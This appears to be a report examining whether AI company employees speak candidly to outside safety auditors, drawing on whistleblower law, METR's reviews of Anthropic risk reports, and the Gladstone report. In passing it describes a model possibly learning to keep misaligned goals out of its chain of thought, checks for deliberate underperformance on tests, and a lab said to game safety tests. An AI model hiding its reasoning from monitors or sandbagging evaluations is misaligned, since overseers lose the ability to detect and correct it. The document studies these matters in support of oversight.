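Korbak and coauthors write that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published an independent measure of this fear. But people who believe they saw someone punished for speaking may stay silent even if that belief is false.

An engineer might once have thought they had a 2% chance of losing their job if they spoke frankly to an auditor (all the numbers here are invented). After the dismissals, they think OpenAI's account is 70% likely to be right, which would leave the risk at 2%. If the researchers are right instead, they think the risk is 20%. Their overall estimate is now 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, nearly four times what it was, even though they mostly believe the company.

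An engineer who fully believes OpenAI's account of the dismissals may grow cautious too. If three experienced colleagues broke the rules while thinking they were following them, the engineer might do the same, and may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help with the fear of breaking the rules by accident, whatever the truth about the dismissals.

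As a technical contact, Korbak was in a riskier position than an ordinary interviewee. A technical contact exchanges messages with an auditor for days or weeks and makes many small decisions about what to share. Someone who answers questions for an hour, at a meeting the company arranged, has much clearer permission to speak. But when the auditor asks a good follow-up question outside the agreed scope, the interviewee has a few seconds to decide whether that permission covers it.

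### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI staff had earlier reasons to be careful. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that both had worked on safety, and Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI said that he did not leave because of the concerns he had raised. As in 2026, the public could not check either account.

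In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff never to criticise the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned as part of their pay. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

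In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the specific allegations thin. One organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the New York Times a single example: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer noted that the agreements might explain why the signatories said so little, but they might also have had little more to tell. An auditor whose interviewees speak in generalities has the same difficulty telling whether they are holding back or have little to report.

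The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An outside auditor fits the last description fairly well. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe giving their names.

OpenAI already had a hotline for anonymous concerns when the letter appeared. By late 2025, it reported that its agreements had no non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee had each promised not to criticise the other. But employees can face informal threats even without a contractual one. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

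### Pressures particular to AI companies

Equity is probably the largest financial pressure. Platformer described OpenAI employees' equity as worth millions of dollars if the company behaved like a conventional startup, and the exit agreements show that at least one company was willing to use equity as a threat. Any effect on what people tell auditors is an inference. Employees who lose their jobs normally lose their unvested equity, which they have yet to earn, even without a special clause. An employee whose $4 million of shares vest evenly over four years would forfeit $3 million if dismissed after one year. A 5% chance of dismissal at that point is an expected loss of $150,000, with no financial gain from speaking to the auditor to offset it.

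Equity also gives staff a reason to protect the company even when nobody threatens them. If a damaging audit delays a product and lowers the share price, every shareholder loses a little money, including the employee who pointed the auditor to the problem.

Frontier companies employ thousands of people, but often only a handful know a particular safety test or incident well. For example, if an auditor's report had contained something that only Korbak, as the technical contact, could have supplied, readers inside OpenAI would have recognized the source without a name. It is not known how often managers try to trace remarks in audit reports.

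Staff also owe their employers confidentiality, and at an AI company almost any precise safety concern involves secret information, such as how the company trained a model or what its security can't stop. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but made exceptions for disclosures inside the company and to regulators. A company normally authorises staff to talk to an auditor it has invited, so doing so shouldn't breach such a clause. But employees who aren't sure how much they are authorised to say may still speak only in general terms.

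Auditors and safety staff often know each other. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for companies, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. How such ties affect interviews is not well documented. An employee might speak more openly to a former colleague whose discretion they trust, but they might also worry that a remark will come up at a party or that the auditor will one day decide whether to hire them. Close ties can also make it harder for a company to tell an approved exchange from a private chat between friends.

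Finally, many safety staff believe in what their employer is trying to do. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, they published a letter that said of the company, "Its mission has been central to our lives." This belief can lead people to speak up, as these three did, or to protect the company. There is no good evidence on how often it leads staff to protect the company.

### Signs of openness

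Staff at AI companies do criticise the industry in public. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand staff from leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety could catch up. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394. They also say that, until the dismissals, OpenAI employees could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to draw on outside experts. Because Korbak and colleagues have a grievance against OpenAI, their account is fairly strong evidence that its culture had been open in many respects.

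However, signing a joint letter is much safer than telling an auditor about a particular failure. A company can't easily dismiss 394 people, and a call for the whole industry to slow down doesn't embarrass colleagues or reveal secrets. An engineer could sign it and never mention that their own team had skipped a test. This fits the finding that people who speak up a lot hold back only slightly less than others.

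OpenAI dismissed Wang less than three months after the July letter, which popularized "pacing", a term she had coined. Hundreds of her colleagues also signed the letter, so the timing is only weak evidence that it was connected to her dismissal, though it might still worry other signatories.

### How common retaliation is

No reliable figure exists for how often AI companies punish staff who raise concerns. General surveys give high but unstable numbers. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research organisation, 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Employers' willingness to retaliate is unlikely to have almost doubled in three years, so changes in the sample, the questions or working conditions during the pandemic probably account for part of the rise.

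Such figures also depend on what employees perceive. Someone who reports misconduct and misses a promotion three months later may blame the report, rightly or wrongly, and a careful manager can retaliate without the employee finding out. "Retaliation" can mean anything from dismissal to coldness from colleagues. These surveys also include only people who chose to report.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied fraud at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. But the study covered only major frauds that became public. Cases where a manager listened and fixed the problem rarely do, so the study can't show what happens to the typical person who raises a concern.

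An engineer who gives an auditor a confidential interview is less exposed than a named whistleblower, and perhaps more exposed than someone who tells their manager about a broken rule. The statistics give an auditor good reason to take the fear seriously, but no way to estimate the risk of a particular interview.

### What company policies promise

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies in late 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. The others described their policies as follows.

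| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy public? | Yes | No, but expected to share more | Code of conduct public; other policies internal | No |
| Can staff report that the company misled outsiders, such as evaluators? | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
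| Protection for disclosures outside the company | "Full" | "Full" | "Full" | Only to a regulator |
| Set penalties for people who retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set procedure for investigating retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row matters most to auditors. If a manager gives an auditor a false picture of a model, staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind can report this under a category meant for such cases. OpenAI staff might have to use a broader category, such as pressure to suppress safety concerns. xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations, so its policy apparently would not cover an employee who knew that a test was misleading but legal.

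OpenAI's "full" protection for outside disclosures is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI chose that answer to a question about disclosures to regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels were unavailable, had a conflict of interest or had failed. But it added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, and METR is not one. OpenAI also listed an independent third party among its reporting channels, but this could mean a firm that runs a hotline.

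These answers are the companies' own descriptions of their rules, so they are weak evidence of whether managers follow them. OpenAI and xAI both reported having no set timelines for acknowledging or resolving a report, which could discourage people who already doubt that anyone will act. The answers also don't show how a company would treat someone it accuses of mishandling information while raising a concern, which is the situation the three researchers describe. The answers predate California's new rules on internal reporting, which took effect in January 2026, so some policies may have changed.

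### What the law protects

When the dismissals became public, Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. The dismissed employees may not legally count as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California law generally protects people who tell the government or someone inside their company, but not people who tell private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations.

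The main laws written for AI follow the same pattern.

| Law or bill | Concern told to a manager or internal channel | Concern told to a regulator | Concern told to a private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for certain safety staff | Yes, for certain safety staff | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only under general labour law | Only under general labour law | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
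| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (as introduced in 2025) | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk roughly means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A skipped safety test would often not meet the first condition, but it might meet the second if the company had promised the test in the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish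 and follow.

An employee's rights can therefore depend on who the auditor is. The law could protect an engineer who tells the company's internal audit team about a concern, but not one who tells METR the same thing. Staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would presumably count as a federal authority, but the UK AI Security Institute belongs to a foreign government and would not. An engineer can gain some of the missing protection by also raising the concern internally, and SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for this. But the company then learns of the concern before the auditor reports it, and may guess who raised it.

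New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which covers reports to supervisors and public bodies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company.

The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive lets a company appoint an outside firm to run its internal reporting channel, so an auditor appointed to do that could receive protected reports, but one who only interviews staff could not. The directive also protects public disclosures in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent, but a confidential interview is not a public disclosure.

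Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. One argument for this is that any group could call itself a safety organisation, and a company couldn't then stop employees from giving it valuable secrets. Against this, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that companies under voluntary rules share only what they want to. The three support AI whistleblowers for a living or have worked inside a frontier lab, so they are hardly neutral.

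The worry about secrets is much weaker when the company has chosen the auditor and bound it to confidentiality. A legislature could protect what staff tell such an auditor without protecting disclosures to everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends both whistleblower protections and safe harbours for third-party evaluators. A safe harbour shields the evaluator from legal action, but an employee who speaks to the evaluator would need separate protection.

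Until the law changes, auditors could seek this protection by contract. The company could promise not to punish staff for answering the auditor's questions in good faith, even if their answers stray outside the agreed scope. It could also give employees the right to enforce that promise themselves. Disputes like the one at OpenAI would still arise, because a company could say that it dismissed someone for a different reason. The contract could adopt SB 53's rule for such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

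## What have staff interviews and surveys shown in assessments of AI companies so far?

Staff at AI companies have answered assessors' questions despite these risks, as four published assessments show. Three concern Anthropic. METR interviewed employees for two of these, and for the third it reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The fourth, a 2024 report for the US State Department, quoted unnamed employees of several companies.

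### A checklist and one interview

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with this conclusion and explained how it got its information.

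Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of statements that a company must confirm or deny in writing. METR had first tried this with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made METR more confident in its test results. Anthropic's checklist had ten statements, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability, and that the model had never appeared to do badly on tests on purpose during training. Anthropic had to briefly explain each answer, and METR could not publish the answers.

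A checklist makes it harder for a company to hide something, because somebody has to put a false statement in writing instead of just leaving an awkward fact out of the report and hoping that nobody asks. The ten statements included a catch-all that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. An honest employee could not confirm that while keeping quiet about a serious problem they knew of.

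But several statements concerned what was "known", and the person filling in a form for a large company may not know what colleagues on other teams have seen. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, presumably so that they could object to any they knew were wrong. It also asked to interview employees who had not read the answers, to check for misrepresentation. The two requests conflict somewhat, because each employee who reads the answers leaves METR with one fewer to question independently.

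Anthropic agreed to the interviews. It posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could privately contact both these volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. Contacting employees who hadn't volunteered is more valuable, because volunteers are probably more comfortable with the company than the average employee, and someone with a serious worry might not want to be seen volunteering.

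METR had interviewed one employee by the time it published its review, about ten weeks after the official start. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the checklist and what this employee believed.

A single interview is weak evidence, and it also gives the interviewee little anonymity. METR doesn't report what it promised the employee about confidentiality. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. If the employee had contradicted the checklist and METR had written that "an employee" disagreed, Anthropic would have seen that sentence and known that it came from one of a handful of people with the right knowledge. With ten interviewees, METR could have reported the same disagreement at much less risk to the person who raised it.

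### The error that turned up in writing

The most important discrepancy in the review, which didn't come from the interview, concerned the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, often called its chain of thought. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful. If training penalises a model for writing down harmful plans, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, which would make its reasoning a poor warning system.

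Anthropic first indicated in its checklist answers that training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This contributed to METR's remaining doubts about the report. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, especially if training had pushed it that way, but still judged the overall risk to be low.

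Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer and corrected it after checking, and there is no sign that anyone was hiding the problem. It looks like either nobody had noticed the problem or only people who weren't closely involved with the checklist knew about it. More interviews might not have helped. If ten engineers all believed that the pressure was negligible, METR could have interviewed all ten and they would have agreed on a wrong answer. Interviews can show whether staff believe what the company has written, but their agreement is useful evidence only if they had some independent way of knowing whether it was true.

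METR's request for detail also mattered. Anthropic could give a one-line confirmation from memory, but someone had to investigate to explain how much pressure there had been. Much of the value of METR's review seems to have come from written exchanges of this kind. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic addressed many of METR's points.

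### A question about whistleblowing

METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or anything it depended on, such as the document describing Opus 4's safety tests. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report. It also said it had received no reports of noncompliance with its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

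This is a sensible question that few auditors are likely to think of, but Anthropic's reply is narrower than the question. It covers only reports that someone had broken the policy, so it would leave out an employee's complaint that a test was misleading if the employee didn't also claim a violation. It also covers only reports that reached the company, so it would be equally true if nobody had a concern, if somebody had gone to a regulator, or if several people had a concern and kept quiet.

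METR could have asked for the number of reports of any kind about the model, including those the company judged unfounded. It made a similar recommendation about incidents with the models themselves, saying that Anthropic should put more effort into collecting and documenting them and share the records with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. Documenting staff concerns and sharing those records would have the same benefit.

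### Sixteen staff and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on its staff much more heavily in its February 2026 risk report. In one section, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of its tests of how well a model works alone had become too easy to be informative, so it based its case mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

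The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven participants chose the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

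This was not quite true. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be right, but that is Anthropic's interpretation. METR thought it would be accurate to say that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

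METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It also notes, as a minor issue, that Anthropic's report slightly overstated the survey's results by omitting the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the tools. The updated version leaves out both issues because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The table lists the remaining objections.

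| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer was "under 50%" | The real figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff estimated the model's potential | People are often poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Title and introduction named the safety threshold at stake | Might nudge staff towards answers that rule the threshold out | Minor |
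| Key question sat under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" | Might anchor staff on a low estimate | Minor |
| Follow-up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Might push answers in one direction | Minor |
| 16 responses | Weak evidence | Minor |

METR used "significant" to mean that an issue added meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for reasons outside the report. These included METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

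The most basic flaw was in the answer options. All sixteen people would have ticked the most reassuring box whether they thought the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months was 45% or 1%. Even if everyone answered candidly, readers of the report couldn't have told a nearly even chance from a negligible one. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

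The survey's wording had subtler problems. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction called it "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. METR thought it was reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose. But respondents could see which answer would be convenient for the company, and they weren't anonymous, since Anthropic knew whom to message afterwards. How much this affected their answers is unknown.

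### What people get wrong about their own work

METR's doubts about the staff's estimates came from a trial it ran in early 2025, in which 16 expert software developers worked on tasks with and without AI tools. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. They misjudged even the direction of the effect, although they knew the work extremely well and had no reason to mislead anyone. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown itself is now only of historical interest.

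METR especially doubted that staff who hadn't spent much time with a model could estimate what it might do with better tools. It recommended that Anthropic report what access the participants had to the model, and for how long.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to join METR's next trial of AI tools because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured benefit of AI too small, because the people who gained most from it stayed away. An open call for interviewees could have a similar problem. If the staff with the most serious concerns are the least willing to volunteer, the interviews will make the company look safer than it is, even if the volunteers are frank.

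### Following up only the unwelcome answers

Anthropic had a good reason to contact the five people whose answers stood out, because the question was complicated and some of them might well have misread it. But it didn't contact the people who gave the convenient answer, who might have misread the question too.

In the invented example below, 16 people answer the same question. Four believe the model will meet the threshold and twelve don't. Because the question is confusing, two of the four mistakenly give the low-risk answer and three of the twelve give the high-risk one. The first round produces five high-risk answers, as in Anthropic's survey.

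| Stage | High-risk answers from the four who believe it | High-risk answers from the twelve who don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After follow-up with the five only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After follow-up with all 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Following up with only the five corrects every mistake that made the model look dangerous but none that made it look safe. Even without pressure on anyone, the total falls to two, which is further from the true number of four than the first total was.

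Pressure to imply low risk would make this problem worse, and METR pointed out that employees might feel more of it in a conversation than in a survey. If a colleague messages someone to ask whether they really meant their answer, they may take it as a hint to change it, even if the colleague is only curious. The two people in the example who meant what they said could then change their answers, and the survey would show unanimous agreement that the threshold was out of reach.

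METR had no reason to think that Anthropic's messages had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the messages. A summary would probably omit details that matter, such as whether the sender was senior to the employee or whether the first message suggested what the right answer was. The full messages would have shown much of this, and an auditor could ask for them next time.

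METR's rating of this issue as minor seems a little generous. Before the follow-up, 11 of 16 people had given the reassuring answer. Afterwards 15 had, and Anthropic's report implied that all 16 had. The follow-up therefore produced the unanimity that the report relied on. It would be fairer to ask everyone the same clarifying question, or to include in the follow-up some randomly chosen people who gave the reassuring answer. It would be better still if the person asking didn't know which answers were convenient.

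Auditors can bias a report in either direction by scrutinising some accounts more than others. For example, an auditor who suspects a cover-up may press reassuring interviewees for hours but accept every alarming story at once, which will bias the report towards alarm.

### Interviews about the pace of research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Of the four cases, this comes closest to using an embedded evaluator, an auditor who works inside the company for weeks or longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mostly on data. But METR's list of the access it received, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes "interviews with relevant staff".

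METR held about fifteen interviews, using a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR interviewed roughly 15 employees. The number of interviews and the number of employees may differ, since METR could have interviewed someone twice, but either way it spoke to many more people than in 2025.

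METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the assessment.

The interviews helped METR explain the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes some of what staff said. One researcher told METR that building a single idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff also described early signs of AI doing more autonomous work in parts of model training. They disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

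METR could not have learned from a benchmark score about experiments that people used to skip. The disagreement among staff is also modest evidence that they spoke fairly freely on this topic. If Anthropic had coached them, or if they had all felt obliged to repeat an official line, METR would probably have heard one explanation instead of several. The disagreement doesn't show that they would have been as frank about a colleague's mistake.

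The topic was somewhat sensitive for Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. A researcher who understood this could have had reason to play down the speed-up. They could also have exaggerated it out of pride in their work or to persuade outsiders to take it seriously.

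Some of what staff reported was of little use as a measurement. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best model inside the company let them do their own work. Their average answer for October was about 12 times faster. METR considered this very loose evidence. Slack users can normally see how their colleagues have reacted, so later voters may have followed earlier ones.

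Even if 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's much lower figure. Suppose that half the time needed to produce a better model is spent on staff's own work and half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. If staff do their half 12 times faster, the whole process takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. An auditor who treated staff's estimates of their own speedup as the company's speedup would therefore greatly overestimate the company's rate of progress, even if those estimates were accurate.

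Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the interviews influenced METR's conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Interviews would have been a poor substitute for this check, since most researchers probably know how much computing power their own team gets but not how the company divides the total.

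METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This is a sensible precaution, but an interviewer who hopes to join a company may avoid an awkward question without realising it, and a reviewer reading the notes won't see that it was avoided.

The assessment was still under way on 1 October, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Nobody has published evidence on whether this made Anthropic staff more careful with METR.

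### Unnamed worries in the Gladstone report

The oldest assessment contains the most alarming testimony and is the hardest to check. In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department on national security risks from advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The report quoted some employees' private concerns without naming them or their companies.

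*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes several of these concerns. One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain a system as capable as a human, even though it expected to build one fairly soon. Gladstone also wrote that many technical staff privately thought security at their labs was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing valuable technology. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab said the lab was gaming safety tests.

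These people told Gladstone things they had not said in public. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and one of the authors, told Perrigo that many of them had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they did. Someone who thinks they can make a dangerous project a little safer from inside has a reason to protect their position even if they aren't afraid of losing a salary or a friend. A confidential conversation lets them pass on a warning without giving up that influence.

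But readers could do little with the warnings. Nobody outside Gladstone could tell which lab had the lax approach, whether the person who said so worked on safety or in a distant department, or whether colleagues would have agreed. Each of the four companies could assume the quotation was about one of the others, and would have struggled to rebut an accusation that might not be about it. None immediately responded to Perrigo's request for comment.

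The 200 experts Gladstone interviewed included people outside the labs, so the figure doesn't show how many lab employees had concerns. Harris said that those who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. That may be true, but Gladstone was gathering material for a report that recommended government action on AI, so worried employees had more reason to talk to it than those who thought their lab was careful. Gladstone also chose which remarks to quote.

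The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 was similarly hard for outsiders to verify. But an auditor could check an employee's testimony without revealing their name, by asking which test the lab had gamed and then examining that test's records. The auditor could then publish what the records showed without mentioning the conversation.

Gladstone may well have heard more in part because the labs did not choose the interviewees, whereas METR in 2025 depended partly on a call that Anthropic had posted. But Gladstone also spoke to far more people, at several companies, about any worry they had, while METR asked one person about a particular set of statements. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

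### How much silence the assessments could have detected

None of the four assessments tried to measure how much staff were withholding, and in each one an employee could have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

| Assessment | What the questions tested | What could have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, 2025 | Whether an employee's beliefs matched the company's written answers | Problems that this one employee didn't know about or chose not to mention |
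| Opus 4.6 survey, 2026 | Whether staff thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher | Serious doubts that fell short of a 50% chance |
| Research pace, 2026 | How fast the company was improving its models, and why | Safety problems that had nothing to do with speed |
| Gladstone report, 2024 | What worried the people who were willing to talk | Anything known only to people who declined |

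If interviews reveal no inconsistency, that should still be some evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely an interview was to reveal one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's checklist contains a false answer that a fifth of the relevant staff know about (both numbers are invented). The auditor interviews randomly chosen staff, and none of them contradicts the checklist. The table shows how likely a false answer still is.

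| If this share of those who know would say so | After one clean interview | After fifteen clean interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 28% | 8% |
| One in ten | 30% | 24% |

One interview barely changes the auditor's estimate in either row. Fifteen interviews in which nobody reports a problem are very reassuring if half of the staff who know about one would speak up, but not if only one in ten would. The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. If they share a reason to stay silent, the fifteen interviews are even less reassuring.

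The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on how candid staff are, which none of these assessments estimated. To estimate it, an auditor would need to confirm a problem by some other means, then find out how many of the people who knew about it mentioned it when asked. Anthropic's corrected answer about training pressure could have provided such a test. Once the company had found the evidence, METR could in principle have looked for staff who already knew about the pressure and asked whether they would have mentioned it in an interview.

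## Did interviews uncover hidden safety problems in other industries?

After an accident at a refinery or on an oil rig, comparing what workers said beforehand with what investigators found gives a rough test of how candid staff are with outsiders. Consultants happened to question workers at two such sites shortly before a disaster. Staff at both spoke of fear and danger, but their warnings did not prevent the accidents.

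### Texas City before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through an old vent that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour caught fire near trailers full of workers.

The manager of BP's Texas City refinery already suspected serious problems when the site brought in the Telos Group, a consultancy, in late 2004 to establish what the manager called the "brutal facts" about safety there. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

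Staff told Telos that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else, and that training was inadequate. Many described dangerous conditions that persisted after workers had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". Senior contractors listed specific hazards they would not expect to find at other plants nearby. The Telos consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment.

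The refinery's leaders accepted the report's findings, and in February 2005 they presented the main ones to two senior BP executives. But BP had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%, and the refinery's manager had reversed less than half of the cut. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the manager summarised the Telos results for all the plant's supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

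The claim had some basis, because BP judged safety largely by injury rates, and those had improved. But injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and indicate very little about the chance of an explosion. BP executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because of the injury figures, despite what more than a hundred people had told the consultants.

The Telos findings that the Chemical Safety Board quotes don't mention the tower. Yet in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in it rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look at the computer records that showed it.

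If most start-ups went this way, the operators probably saw overfilling the tower as the normal way to start it, so they may not have been hiding anything. People at NASA similarly came to see damaged booster seals as normal before the loss of the shuttle Challenger. An interviewer who asked the operators what worried them might have heard about worn equipment and short staffing, but not about the tower.

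### Five weeks before Deepwater Horizon

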